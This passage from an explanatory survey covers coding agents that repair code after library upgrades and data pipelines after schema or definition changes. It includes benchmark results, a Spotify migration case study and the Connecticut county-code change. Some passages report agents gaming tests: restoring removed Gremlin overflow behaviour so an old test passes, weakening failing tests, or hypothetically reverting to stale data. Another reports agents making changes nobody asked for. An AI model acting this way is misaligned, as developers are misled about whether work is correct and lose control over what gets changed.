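Both lists contain the number 1, so the test failed only because the types differed. Luo and colleagues describe the case as a repair that stopped halfway, which is fair, though it is less clear that the result was broken. The library's migration guide, which they quote, says to either use `int64` in the calling code or convert the value to `int`. The agents in effect mixed the two. The program would probably have worked on a 64-bit machine, but on a 32-bit machine, an ID above 2,147,483,647 would not fit in an `int`.

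The function is also internal, since Go makes a function private to its package when its name starts with a lowercase letter. The held-out test therefore passes only if the repair uses the type the developers chose, even though no outside user sees that type. Some of the 1,262 failures may be similar cases, in which a reviewer would have asked for a tidier change rather than rejected the repair.

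### An old behavior put back

In another task, the upgrade changed a result rather than a type. The task moves ArcadeDB, a database that supports the Gremlin query language, from version 3.7.4 to 3.8.0 of Apache TinkerPop, the project that maintains Gremlin.

A proposal on Apache TinkerPop's mailing list explains that in version 3.7.3, a sum that exceeded the limit of its type silently wrapped around to the other end of the range. Adding one to the largest Java `long`, 9,223,372,036,854,775,807, gave −9,223,372,036,854,775,808. Version 3.8.0 instead converts an overflowing whole number to the next larger type. The sequence has no type larger than `long`, so a query that overflows a `long` stops with an error.

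The change was well advertised. Apache TinkerPop's upgrade guide lists it as breaking, and Greer (2025), in *Apache TinkerPop 3.8.0 Released*, told users to consult the upgrade documentation carefully. ArcadeDB's developers rewrote their test to match. In simplified form:

```
// Old test: expects the wrapped number
result = gremlin("Long.MAX_VALUE + 1")
assert result == Long.MAX_VALUE + 1

// New test: expects an error
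assertThrows("long overflow", gremlin("Long.MAX_VALUE + 1"))
```

In Java, `Long.MAX_VALUE + 1` itself wraps around, so the old test checked that Gremlin gave the same wrong number as Java.

GPT-5.5 failed this task in both Codex and Copilot CLI. TinkerPop's maintainers had made sums that overflow raise an error instead of silently wrapping around to a wrong number. Each agent restored the old behavior by adding or changing a local version of TinkerPop's number-handling code.

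The old test probably encouraged this, because it was still in the repository and restoring the old behavior made it pass. An agent normally has good reason to trust existing tests, but after an upgrade some of them check for behavior that no longer exists. In 142 of the 203 tasks, the developers changed existing expectations or test data to match the new version. A strict rule against editing tests would hinder a correct repair in many of these tasks, but without any rule, an agent can make a failing test pass by weakening it.

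What the agents did can also be defended, since a team might want to shield its own users from an upstream change, at least until its next major release. ArcadeDB's developers chose not to, but that decision was not in the code the agents saw.

### Instructions for a complete upgrade

Luo and colleagues turned these two cases into DepUpgrader, a short set of written instructions that contains no solutions to particular tasks. It tells the agent to:

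1. Confirm the target version in the manifest and lockfile.
2. Read the documentation for that exact version, or the installed code, and record each old call, its replacement, the edit it requires and the evidence for it.
3. Search the whole project for affected code, including local functions that wrap the library.
4. Make the smallest consistent set of edits.
5. Run the build and tests after the last edit, search again for old calls, and inspect the changes.

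With GPT-5.5 in Copilot CLI, these instructions raised the number of completed tasks from 100 to 115 (49.3% to 56.7%). In Codex, the number rose from 99 to 105 (48.8% to 51.7%).

The researchers wrote the instructions after studying failures on the same 203 tasks, so the gains may be smaller on new ones. An agent may also fail a task on one run and complete it on the next. When Chen and colleagues ran every case three times, qwen3-coder without help repaired 68 of 100 cases at least once but only 33 all three times. The six additional tasks in Codex could therefore easily be luck, though the 15 in Copilot CLI are more convincing. Since the instructions take almost no effort to add, even a small gain would be worthwhile.

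### Choosing the right evidence

Documentation helps only if the agent can find the relevant part. In *DepRepair*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this on 95 upgrades of ten popular libraries. Their benchmark is also called DepBench, but its tasks are different.

Their method first has a language model reduce the release notes and migration guides to short rules. For JUnit, a Java testing library, one rule for the move from version 4 to version 5 is essentially:

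```
old:  org.junit.Before
new:  org.junit.jupiter.api.BeforeEach
edit: change the import and the annotation
```

DepRepair then searches the project for every use of the old names. It also classifies the upgrade, for instance as a simple renaming or a change in the library's whole design, and adds matching advice. The model receives the rules, the locations, the advice and the source code in a single request and returns a patch. The researchers compared this with giving the model no upstream evidence and with giving it the raw documentation:

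| System | No upstream evidence | Raw documentation | DepRepair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, single request | 82.1% | 74.7% | 89.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, single request | 71.6% | 61.1% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 87.4% | 73.7% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 81.1% | 57.9% | not tested |

Raw documentation lowered every score, by between 7 and 23 percentage points. DepRepair did better than a single request without evidence, but it beat the two agents without evidence by only two tasks and one task respectively, differences small enough to be due to chance. Yang and colleagues did not let the agents build the project or run its tests while working. An agent that could test its edits might recover from a misleading changelog, so raw documentation could do less harm in normal use.

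The paper attributes the drop to models often returning no patch when given a long changelog, but its counts don't fully support this. It reports that Codex without upstream evidence returned an empty patch for 21 of the 95 tasks, which would leave at most 74 successes, but it credits Codex with 83. The pass rates are probably more reliable, since they come from running each project's tests.

GPT-5.5 in Codex scored 87.4% on this benchmark without running any tests, but 48.8% on DEPBENCH. The gap is probably due to the choice of libraries. This benchmark uses well-known upgrades, such as JUnit 4 to 5 and Vue 2 to 3, which have detailed guides, and the models have probably seen thousands of worked examples. DEPBENCH uses whatever upgrades occurred in its repositories. Even among the well-known upgrades, difficulty varied with the type of change. In the researchers' breakdown by type, which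 leaves out the raw-documentation runs, every system scored 100% when only import paths had moved and 55% to 70% when the library's design had changed.

*LLM Agents for Automated Dependency Upgrades* (Tawosi, Alamir and colleagues, 2025), a small study at JPMorgan, also suggests that good documentation matters. The researchers had GPT-4o agents upgrade three artificial Java projects and compared the edits with a developer's. For the upgrade with the most thorough migration guide, the agents removed 48 of the 62 lines that the developer removed. For the other two, they removed five of 37 and five of 31. The study's headline precision of 71.4% comes from the second project, where five of the agents' seven removals were correct, and doesn't count the 32 lines they should have removed but didn't. When the agents are stuck, the system stops and can hand over to a developer with a summary of what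 they tried.

### Finding the change by running both versions

Documentation doesn't help when the maintainers never mention a change, so Chen and colleagues take their evidence from the library's code. Comparing two versions in full is impractical because the median difference in their 100 cases was 115,866 lines. Their tool, BBCFixer, narrows down the differences by running the failing test once with each version and recording every call into the library and the value it returns.

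Suppose the test calls three library functions:

| Call | Old version returns | New version returns |
|---|---|---|
| `parse_cfg` | the same settings | the same settings |
| `format_date` | 2026-08-11 | 11/08/2026 |
| `render` | a page with the old date | a page with the new date |

The first function behaves as before. The other two return different results, but `render` does so only because it receives the changed date. When several calls from the same part of the program differ, BBCFixer picks the earliest, here `format_date`. It then extracts the parts of the version comparison that mention this function, including changes to the library's own tests, and gives them to the agent before the agent starts.

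This raised qwen3-coder's average success rate from 49.7% to 58.0% and GLM-4.5-Air's from 60.0% to 67.3%. An alternative method, in which the agent itself searched changelogs and commit messages, had success rates of 38.0% and 61.7%. In about half of the failed qwen3-coder runs that the researchers read, the agent had used most of its budget on the search. With BBCFixer, a successful repair cost less than ten cents on either model.

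On the chat-bot plugin described earlier, the agent working alone kept editing the function named in the failing tests and reached its limit of 100 steps without changing the call to `_.sample()`. With BBCFixer's evidence, it identified that call within five steps and had repaired it after 26.

The method needs a failing test to run under the two versions, so it would not work if the plugin had no test for its polls. The researchers also have not tested it with stronger models, which inspect the library more often without being prompted and may gain less.

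### Writing a repair once for many projects

A breaking change in a popular library forces many projects to make nearly the same edit. Reyes, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *Agentic Generation of AST Transformation Rules for Fixing Breaking Updates*, have an agent write a small program that makes the edit, so that other projects can run it too. One such program handles an upgrade of SnakeYAML, a Java library for reading configuration files. It finds every call of the first form and changes it to the second:

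```
new Constructor()                       // version 1.33
new Constructor(new LoaderOptions())    // version 2.0
```

One study tested GPT-5.4-mini, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-v3.2 and Gemini-3.1-Pro on 157 compile failures from BUMP. The best configuration had a fix rate of 78.6%. When the successful repair programs were run on other projects broken by the same upgrade, a third of the attempts worked. The success rate was 80% or higher for upgrades where all the projects used the changed part of the library in the same way. A repair counted as successful if it removed the compile error, so these figures provide little information about changes in behavior.

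### Which upgrades the scores cover

DEPBENCH leaves out every upgrade that needed only a new version number, which is probably all that most upgrades need. In *When Should Dependency Updates Invoke Repair Agents?*, Fan, Yin and Chen (2026) examined 497 dependency updates on GitHub and found that 72 (14.5%) needed real repair. They searched for updates using words such as "fix" and "rollback", so the share among all updates is likely lower. If agents correctly handled every routine update and half of those needing repair, about 7% of the updates in such a sample would still go wrong.

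It is hard to tell in advance which updates will need repair. The same researchers trained a simple classifier on pull request titles and whether a bot had opened each request. The fifth of updates it ranked riskiest included 37 of the 72 that needed repair. A team that sent only that fifth to an agent would save most of the cost but miss nearly half of the repairs.

DEPBENCH's selection also makes it easier in one respect, because it includes only upgrades that developers finished and merged. It leaves out the ones they gave up on, which may be the hardest. The original pull requests are public, and the models may have seen some of them in training. Each task starts from code that people have maintained, whereas Lam, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Chain*, make agents build each upgrade on their own earlier work. The target version is also fixed, so the scores don't show whether an agent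 would choose a secure one. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* that evaluations rarely score this.

The November 2026 revision of DEPBENCH still reports results only for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all of which have successors. Newer models would probably score higher, just as GPT-6 Astra outscored the older GPT-5.6 Sol on the unchanged tasks in *SWE-Shift*. Better models should leave fewer migrations unfinished and run into fewer installation problems. They would gain less on tasks like the GitLab one, where the held-out tests accept only one of several reasonable repairs and the agent has to guess which one the developers chose.

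## Repairing data pipelines after a schema change

Repairs to data pipelines are usually harder to check than repairs after a library upgrade. Every project in DEPBENCH has tests that fail until someone adapts the code. Data pipelines consist largely of SQL queries, written in the standard language for retrieving and combining database tables, and many of them have no tests. A database rejects a query that names a missing column, but it accepts almost any existing column of a suitable type in its place.

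A schema change usually stops the pipeline with an error, as it did in Kothari's tests. Once someone has edited the query to use the new column names, the pipeline runs again, but it may add up the wrong column without raising an error.

### From the changed column to a pull request

A careful repair has six steps:

1. Find the affected code. Lineage, a record of which datasets and programs derive from which others, lists everything that reads the changed table, directly or through other tables.
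2. Map the fields. For each old column the code uses, decide which new column or combination of columns now holds the same information.
3. Rewrite the queries to use the new columns.
4. Run them on a sample of real data, and write the results somewhere other than the live tables.
5. Compare the results with the old ones for the same rows, and explain every difference.
6. Propose the change in a pull request to the people who own the code.

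The first step, finding what the change affects, takes more than searching for the column's name. A dashboard may use the orders table through three intermediate tables, none of which has a column called `amount`. Table-level lineage finds the dashboard, but it also lists programs that only count orders and need no repair. Column-level lineage leaves those out. Neither finds uses outside the systems the lineage tool tracks, such as a spreadsheet into which someone pastes the totals every Monday.

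Coding agents can do most of this work mechanically. The mapping is different, because it depends on what the columns mean.

### Three queries that all run

Suppose the payment company from the shop example lets customers pay part of an order with a gift voucher. It splits `amount` into two columns, `card_amount` and `voucher_amount`, and leaves the second empty when the customer used no voucher.

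| Shop | Old `amount` | New `card_amount` | New `voucher_amount` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 120 | 100 | 20 |
| 7 | 60 | 60 | empty |
| 9 | 240 | 240 | empty |
| 12 | 60 | 40 | 20 |

The old query fails because `amount` no longer exists. At least three replacements run without an error:

```
SELECT SUM(card_amount) FROM orders;
-- result: 440

SELECT SUM(card_amount + voucher_amount) FROM orders;
-- result: 180

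SELECT SUM(card_amount + COALESCE(voucher_amount, 0)) FROM orders;
-- result: 480
```

Using only the card payments leaves out 40 dollars. Adding the two columns leaves out more, because in SQL a number plus an empty value is an empty value, and `SUM` skips empty values. Both orders without a voucher therefore drop out of the total. `COALESCE` replaces each empty value with zero, which restores the old total of 480.

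Comparing the results with the old table would expose the two wrong queries, but only if the sample includes orders with and without vouchers. If the team tests the repair on shop 9, where the customer paid entirely by card, both the card-only query and the `COALESCE` query give 240. Comparing individual rows is also safer than comparing totals, since errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

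A repaired total may match the old one exactly and still be wrong. Some businesses count a voucher as a sale on the day they sell it. If the chain does this, counting the voucher again when the customer spends it would inflate sales, and 440 is the better figure. The old column gave the chain no way to separate the two. Whoever uses the report has to decide whether the repaired version should preserve the old total or correct it, and the answer is not in either schema.

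### Spotify's dataset migration

Spotify's *Background Coding Agents*, a blog post of April 2026, describes the same work on a far larger scale. Spotify wanted to replace two of its most heavily used datasets about users with versions that had more fields. About 1,800 pipelines read the old datasets directly, and several thousand more depended on them indirectly. The company had six months to move the pipelines that read them directly.

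Spotify gave much of the work to Honk, its internal coding agent, which runs on Claude Code. The post does not name the underlying model. The task was easier than most schema repairs in one respect, because Spotify owned the datasets and its engineers knew what every old and new field meant.

Finding the affected code was fairly simple. Backstage, Spotify's developer portal, records the lineage of each dataset and listed the pipelines that used it. The engineers then used code search to find the repositories to change. Writing the agent's instructions took the most time.

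The pipelines used three frameworks. Two of them, BigQuery Runner and dbt, are based on SQL, and teams across the company use them in much the same way. dbt is a widely used tool that arranges SQL queries into a pipeline, with each query producing a table for the next. The third, Scio, uses the programming language Scala and gives teams more freedom, so its pipelines vary a great deal.

At the time, Honk could not look up a dataset's schema or read outside documentation. Spotify had set this limit to narrow what the agent might do, but one set of instructions then had to cover every case. For the Scio framework, those instructions became unwieldy, and the team dropped it from the automated migration.

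For the other two, the engineers started with a migration guide written for people and had Claude turn it into instructions for the agent. Where these instructions did not specify which new field replaced an old one, Honk guessed, often wrongly. The engineers fixed this by listing every mapping in tables, after which they saw "solid performance across the majority of target repositories". Yang and colleagues found something similar for library upgrades, where raw documentation lowered the models' scores and short explicit rules raised them.

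Some fields had no single right replacement, because the choice depended on what a team used the data for. The engineers told Honk to leave those fields unchanged and add a comment with a link to the guide for people. A mapping table of this kind for the shop example might look like this:

| Old field | New field | Instruction to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| `shop_id` | `store_id` | Replace |
| `amount`, in reports of order value | `card_amount` plus `voucher_amount`, counting empty as zero | Replace |
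| `amount`, in reports of income | Depends on how the team books vouchers | Leave unchanged and link to the guide |

Leaving a field alone is safer than guessing its replacement. If the owner overlooks the comment, the query will normally fail once the old column is gone, whereas a query with the wrong replacement would keep running.

The migration also lacked an automatic check, because the BigQuery Runner and dbt repositories rarely had tests that ran when the code was built. Honk can usually run a project's tests and revise its work when they fail, but here the teams that owned the pipelines had to test the changes by hand before merging them. Spotify ended up using the agent where its mistakes were hardest to catch, because the unwieldy framework had better tests.

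In all, Spotify rolled out 240 automated pull requests. It does not report how many were merged, how many needed corrections, or how many of the 1,800 pipelines they covered. Coverage can't be calculated by dividing 240 by 1,800, because one repository can hold several pipelines.

The reported saving is also doubtful. Spotify estimates that migrating all the pipelines by hand would have taken about ten engineering weeks, and it reports saving the same ten weeks. Both figures can be right only if the automated migration took no time, but the engineers wrote and rewrote the instructions and tried to include Scio before giving up on it, and the owning teams tested the results by hand. The ten-week estimate also looks low. At 40 hours a week, it allows about 13 minutes for each of the 1,800 pipelines. Spotify has an interest in a favorable figure because it offers Fleetshift, the tool that distributed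 the pull requests, to other companies as part of its Portal product.

The case still suggests that working out the mappings is harder for an agent than editing the queries. The agent could edit hundreds of queries once it had the mappings, but people who knew the data had to supply them.

### Which schema changes are hardest

*EvoSchema* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) measured how ten types of schema change affect models that write SQL. Each model received a question in English and a description of the relevant tables, and wrote a query to answer it. The researchers kept the question the same while adding, removing, renaming, splitting or merging columns or whole tables.

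The models never saw an old query that they could adapt or that might mislead them, so this is not quite a repair task. They also could not run a query and revise it, as a coding agent would. The results are better evidence about which table layouts are hard to query than about how often agents repair a pipeline correctly.

The researchers tested four small open models (Code Llama 7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and SQLCoder 7B), along with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They trained each open model twice, once on questions with the original tables and once on those plus examples with changed tables. The percentages below are the shares of queries that returned the right result:

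| Change | Questions | Code Llama, original tables only | Code Llama, with changed tables | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,068 | 58% | 57% | 47% |
| Columns added | 846 | 57% | 55% | 46% |
| Columns removed | 1,076 | 59% | 57% | 47% |
| Columns renamed | 947 | 54% | 52% | 45% |
| Columns split | 37 | 41% | 62% | 46% |
| Columns merged | 44 | 70% | 70% | 68% |
| Tables added | 1,014 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
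| Tables renamed | 1,063 | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Tables split | 824 | 38% | 46% | 47% |
| Tables merged | 569 | 43% | 45% | 45% |

The rows cover different sets of questions, so small differences between them mean little. The 70% for merged columns, for instance, comes from 44 questions and does not show that merging columns helps. The split-column figures are just as uncertain. But the large drops for added, split and merged tables are based on hundreds of questions, and the other three open models show much the same pattern.

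Changes to tables are harder because they affect the structure of the query. Renaming a column changes only a word of the query, but when someone splits a table, the model must work out which of the new tables holds each column and how to match rows between them. In the shop example, the payment company might move `amount` from `orders` into a separate `payments` table. The query would then have to join the two by order number, and a wrong join could drop orders or count them twice.

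Each type of table change caused a different mistake. When the researchers added irrelevant tables, the open models tended to join every table they saw, possibly because their training had included only the tables each question needed. Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by adding irrelevant tables to Code Llama's training. Its score for choosing the right tables rose from 58 to 88 out of 100 when the test included extra tables. Its score on split tables fell from 72 to 67, so the habit of joining every table does not explain the trouble with splits.

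Merging tables mainly made it harder to choose the right columns. Code Llama's score for choosing columns fell from 81 to 66, while its score for choosing tables fell only from 90 to 85. A merged table has more columns, often with similar names, and the table's name no longer helps to distinguish them.

GPT-4 barely showed this pattern. Its results stayed within two points of the original 47% for every type of change except merged columns. It scored lower than Code Llama on the unchanged tables, probably because the researchers had not trained it on this dataset, but it was much less sensitive to the layout. The finding that table changes hurt more therefore applies mainly to small models trained on fixed schemas. All six models are several generations old, and current agents are probably closer to GPT-4 than to Code Llama in their sensitivity to layout.

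Examples helped GPT-4 with split columns. Most of these columns held names, addresses or dates, such as a date of birth divided into year, month and day. When people graded the queries, GPT-4 scored 46% without examples and 59% after seeing three worked examples of changed schemas. The difference is only five questions out of 37, though it fits Spotify's experience with mapping tables. For the other types of change, the examples made little difference or lowered the score.

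Sometimes no mapping to the new schema exists, and the model should say so. Zhang and colleagues also removed columns or tables that a question needed, and trained Code Llama to decline in such cases. It declined about 84% of the time and wrote a query anyway the other 16%. The training also made it refuse about 8% of the original questions, all of which had answers. In a real pipeline, inventing a query is usually worse than refusing an answerable question, because a refusal is visible and an invented query may go unnoticed.

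### Building a pipeline and maintaining one

Most benchmarks for data engineering test whether an agent can build a pipeline. One of these, *ELT-Bench* (Jin, Zhu and Kang, 2025), sets 100 extract, load, transform (ELT) tasks. In each task, the agent copies data from several sources into a data warehouse, a central database for analysis, and then writes queries that turn it into the required tables. Together, the tasks have 835 source tables and 203 output tables. The best agent, OpenHands with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, loaded the data correctly in 73% of tasks but produced only 11.3% of the output tables correctly.

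*ELT-Bench-Verified* (Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues, 2026) found that these low scores came partly from old models and partly from faulty grading. It used SWE-Agent, another harness from the original study, and changed only the model. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, SWE-Agent had loaded the data in 37% of tasks and produced 1% of the output tables. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 96% and 22.7%.

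The researchers then examined 81 tasks in which the newer model had produced tables but failed grading. Claude Opus 4.5 looked for the cause of each mismatched column, and a data engineer reviewed its reports. In 82.7% of the tasks, at least one mismatch was caused by a problem in the benchmark. Some grading scripts rejected correct values because they were formatted differently, for example in how true and false were written. Some task descriptions were ambiguous, and for 30 columns no reasonable query could reproduce the supposedly correct values.

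Correcting the scripts and removing those 30 columns raised the score from 22.7% to 32.5% (from 46 to 66 of the 203 tables) with the same agent and model. The 82.7% figure overstates the importance of the faults, because a single bad column was enough to count a task as affected, and two-thirds of the 660 mismatched columns were the agent's own mistakes. The researchers kept the ambiguous descriptions because they thought agents should be able to deal with ambiguity.

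Building tasks are a poor measure of how well an agent maintains pipelines, because an agent repairing a pipeline has to work out what the existing code was meant to do and preserve it, while an agent building one is given a description of the result. *DAComp* (Lei, Meng and colleagues, 2025) scores the two separately, with 30 tasks that start from scratch and 50 that change an existing project. GPT-5 did best on both. Under a strict rule that gives a step no credit if any step upstream of it is wrong, it scored 30.8 out of 100 on building and 38.8 on changing. Six of the seven models scored higher on changing, possibly because those tasks required less than half as much code.

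The strict rule matters for repairs because one wrong mapping corrupts every table downstream. When the researchers gave each step of the building tasks correct inputs, GPT-5's score doubled to 62.0. GPT-5 got every part right in only 20% of the tasks that changed an existing project, even with eight attempts. Those changes came from new business requirements rather than an upstream source, so the agent received a specification of what to do.

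*ADE-bench* is closer to everyday maintenance. Benn Stancil, the founder of the analytics company Mode, developed it with dbt Labs. Each task provides a dbt project, a database and a request. In many tasks, a script first breaks something, for example by deleting a query, and the agent has to find and repair the damage. The benchmark then compares the resulting tables with an answer key.

In *Building a better data agent benchmark*, Stancil reports that agents were good at finding faults visible in the code and worse at finding those that required querying the data, such as a bad value that breaks a join or a filter that looks for the wrong text. Choosing between `card_amount` and `voucher_amount` is a problem of the second kind. Stancil also found that agents with vague instructions often fixed the fault and then made other changes that nobody had asked for.

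*Introducing ADE-bench* (Chubb, January 2026) reported that Codex with GPT-5.1 and an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 each passed 56% of the tests. Stancil warned against reading much into that number and described it as a baseline for comparisons. The article also promotes Fusion, dbt Labs' own engine for running dbt projects, and credits it with a significant improvement but does not give the new pass rate.

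Other companies have since used the benchmark to advertise their own agents. Paradime ran 43 tasks in April 2026, and its agent, DinoAI, solved 38 of them with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Snowflake's Cortex Code solved 28, dbt Labs' entry 25 and plain Claude Code 17. The tasks are public, so a company can tune its product to them, and a high score may not carry over to a customer's own project.

Snowflake, which sells a data warehouse, came first on a benchmark of its own. It developed data-eng-bench with Bespoke Labs and tested Cortex Code, which it shortens to CoCo, against two general-purpose harnesses. The 103 tasks share one retail database with 579 source tables. An agent solves a task only if its tables pass every one of 10 to 50 hidden checks. Snowflake ran each task three times:

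| Model | Harness | Average success | Solved in all three runs | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | CoCo | 73.8% | 64.1% | $0.76 |
| Opus 5 | Claude Code | 69.6% | 60.2% | $2.96 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | CoCo | 64.1% | 55.3% | $0.36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 60.5% | 49.5% | $0.54 |
| Sonnet 5 | CoCo | 56.6% | 40.8% | $0.66 |
| Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 56.6% | 40.8% | $1.53 |

CoCo succeeded on at most about four more tasks, which could be chance. The difference in cost is much larger. The column for all three runs matters more to a team that wants to leave an agent unattended. With Opus 5 in CoCo, about one task in ten succeeded on average but not in all three runs.

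The scores are weak evidence about repair, however. The agent must build something new in 84 of the 103 tasks and fix a broken query in only 19. Snowflake does not publish a separate result for those 19. The best average, 73.8%, corresponds to about 76 tasks, so that agent could have solved anywhere from none to all of the repairs.

Benchmarks that check only the final tables also don't measure whether an agent diagnosed the fault correctly. *DataTrace* (2026) tests whether an agent finds the pipeline step that caused a fault, and whether it does so from the right evidence. None of the other benchmarks described here reports a separate score for repairing a pipeline after an upstream schema change, which a team would need before relying on an agent for that work.

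### A design for self-repairing pipelines

Some designs limit the damage a wrong repair can do. Tagliabue and Greco (2025), in *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents*, describe one for the Bauplan platform, which their company sells. On Bauplan, a program can write its changes to a branch, a separate version of the data, much as programmers do with code. The live tables stay the same until someone merges the branch.

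A repair, as they and the later *Trustworthy AI in the Agentic Lakehouse* (2025) set it out, goes as follows:

1. A pipeline run fails. Because the run wrote to its own branch, people downstream still see the last complete set of tables.
2. An engineer asks an agent for a repair and writes a verifier, a short program that decides whether the new tables are acceptable.
3. The agent reads the error logs, inspects the tables, edits the code and runs it on a new branch.
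4. The platform runs the verifier on that branch. If the verifier rejects the tables, the platform does not merge them.
5. If the verifier accepts them, the engineer reviews the work and merges all the new tables at once.

The protection against a wrong mapping depends on the verifier. For the split column, an engineer might write one of these:

```
def weak_verifier(branch):
    return total_sales(branch, day="2026-03-01") > 0

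def strong_verifier(branch):
    return total_sales(branch, day="2026-03-01") == 480
```

The weak verifier accepts all three of the earlier queries, including the one that reports 180. The strong verifier accepts only the query that restores the old total, but the engineer can write this verifier only for a day whose correct total is known. Tagliabue and Greco claim that under this design, agents are no more able than humans to push silent bugs into production. The comparison with humans is essential, since a person who writes a weak verifier and skims the review lets the same bug through.

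Tagliabue and Greco tested their design in a single demonstration, simulating a conflict between the Python libraries NumPy 2.0 and pandas 2.0 that made a pipeline crash. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the logs, created branches from live data and tested code on them. Other models did worse, and GPT-5-mini failed, but the live data stayed intact. Tagliabue and Greco present the demonstration as evidence that the design is feasible and publish no success rates.

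The demonstration supports the claim that a failed repair need not damage live tables, but it provides no evidence on schema changes. It involved a library conflict, which causes a crash with an error message and is fixed by choosing compatible versions, so the agent never had to decide what a column meant.

*Grounded Inference* (O'Neill, 2026) proposes a design specifically for schema drift. A model writes new code for reading the changed data, and ordinary software runs that code in isolation on a sample. The model then compares the output with the publisher's documentation. If an attempt succeeds, the system opens a pull request. After a limited number of failures, for example three, it stops and passes the case to an engineer.

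This adds a check of meaning without requiring a person to write a verifier. But the same model writes the code and judges it, so it may misread the documentation the same way twice, even though the system clears its memory in between. If the publisher has not documented the change, the model has little to check the code against. O'Neill has not tested the design.

Commercial products are moving in the same direction. Eshun and colleagues describe Genie ZeroOps, which the data platform company Databricks announced in mid-2026 and first released as a preview. The tool traces a failure through the data's lineage, tests possible repairs on a copy of the data, and applies one after a user approves it. It can do this because Databricks runs the pipelines and holds the lineage, and it does not cover pipelines that run elsewhere. A company whose data passes through several vendors' systems would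 still have to trace the change across them itself.

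## When a data source changes its definitions or methods

A definition change, such as the payment company's decision to leave sales tax out of `amount`, is the hardest kind to handle. The code still runs, and the explanation is usually in a notice or methodology document outside the repository, where a coding agent may never look.

Official statistics offer well-documented cases, because agencies announce their changes and explain them at length.

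### How Connecticut drops out of a join

The US Census Bureau publishes many figures by county and gives each county a five-digit code. Connecticut abolished its county governments in 1960, but the Bureau kept reporting figures for the state's eight counties for decades. The Bureau replaced the counties with nine planning regions, which are groups of towns that can share services such as emergency management, in a notice of June 6, 2022, titled *Change to County-Equivalents in the State of Connecticut*. The old codes were the odd numbers from 09001 to 09015, and the new ones run from 09110 to 09190 in steps of ten. A table of county populations still has the same columns and data types, so comparing its schemas from before and after the change shows no difference.

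Suppose a program calculates the US population by joining the latest figures to a list of counties that someone saved in 2020:

```
SELECT SUM(p.population)
FROM population_2025 AS p
JOIN counties_2020 AS c
  ON p.county_code = c.county_code;
```

This is an inner join, so it keeps only matching rows. None of the nine new codes is on the old list, so the join drops the whole state.

| | Population, July 2025 |
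|---|---|
| United States | 341,784,857 |
| Connecticut | 3,688,496 |
| Total the program reports | 338,096,361 |

The program loses 1.08% of the population, so a pipeline that stops only when the national total is off by more than 5% will keep running. Only California, Texas, Florida and New York have enough people for the loss of any one of them to trigger such a check.

A tolerance of 1% might not catch the error either. The Census Bureau's *U.S. Population Growth Slows Due to Historic Decline in Net International Migration* (2026) reports that the country gained 1.8 million people in the year to July 2025. If the check compares the new total with the previous year's, this growth offsets nearly half of the loss, and the total appears to fall by only 0.56%. Counting the states would expose the error.

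The new codes at least make the change detectable. After a commenter's suggestion, the Census Bureau replaced the codes it had first proposed to make the new series clearly distinct from the old one. If a planning region had taken over a county's code, the join would have matched the two and combined figures for different areas.

Researchers have run into this problem. *Where Did Connecticut Go?* (2026), a post by NaNDA, a neighborhood-data archive at the University of Michigan, explains why the state disappears when users merge some of the archive's files with data from 2022 or later. The post appeared three and a half years after the Census notice.

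The Census Bureau made a similar mistake itself. When people leave a question blank in its American Community Survey, it fills the gap with another respondent's answer. In 2022, its software excluded everyone who reported living in a Connecticut county a year earlier from the respondents whose answers could be used this way. As a result, the published figures showed too many people moving to Connecticut from other states and too few leaving the state or moving within it, according to the Bureau's *Data Processing Error for Migration Originating in Connecticut in 2022 ACS* (2024). The Bureau found the error only after the release.

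### Why new codes alone do not repair the program

The boundaries changed as well as the codes, so an agent can't simply replace each old code with a new one. In its notice, the Census Bureau lists the counties beside the planning regions that roughly correspond to them. An agent that mistook this list for an exact mapping would introduce errors of very different sizes:

| Old county | Population in 2020 | Closest planning region | Population in 2020 | Difference |
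|---|---|---|---|---|
| New London | 268,555 | Southeastern Connecticut | 280,430 | +4% |
| Middlesex | 164,245 | Lower Connecticut River Valley | 174,225 | +6% |
| Windham | 116,418 | Northeastern Connecticut | 95,348 | −18% |
| Litchfield | 185,186 | Northwest Hills | 112,503 | −39% |

The Bureau instead suggests building the new regions from figures for their towns. This gives exact results for counts such as population or housing units, but it doesn't work for median income, because a region's median can't be calculated from its towns' medians.

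Data for census tracts, the small areas behind most neighborhood statistics, is easier to repair. All 879 tracts in Connecticut received new codes because a tract's code includes its county's code, but their boundaries stayed the same. NaNDA therefore points users to a table that matches each old tract code to the new one.

The right codes for an agent to use also depend on the table and its publisher, as well as the year. The Census Bureau's *Change to County-Equivalents in the State of Connecticut for 2022 ACS* (2023) lists exceptions to the 2022 switch to the new regions. Survey tables for 2018–2022 that combine counties with metropolitan areas still use the old counties, while the Bureau recalculated some figures for 2018, 2019 and 2021 to fit the new regions. Other federal agencies may also keep the old counties, because the Bureau has no authority over those agencies.

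If a test in the repository expects eight counties, an agent could make it pass by going back to an old population file. That would repeat the mistake from the Gremlin upgrade, where agents restored a behavior the maintainers had removed on purpose.

### A break in the employment figures

A change of method can be harder to spot than the Connecticut change, because even the codes stay the same. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) estimates employment from a monthly household survey. Each respondent has a weight, which makes the sample match the Census Bureau's estimates of the population by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Since January 2026, the weights have followed new population estimates that use more demographic detail from the 2020 census. In BLS's *Adjustments to Household Survey Population Estimates in January 2026* (2026), the agency recalculated December 2025 with the new weights:

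| December 2025 | As published | With new weights | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population aged 16 and over | 274.816 million | 274.585 million | −0.1% |
| Employed | 163.720 million | 162.288 million | −0.9% |
| Employed, White | 123.518 million | 118.846 million | −3.8% |
| Employed, Asian | 12.557 million | 13.450 million | +7.1% |
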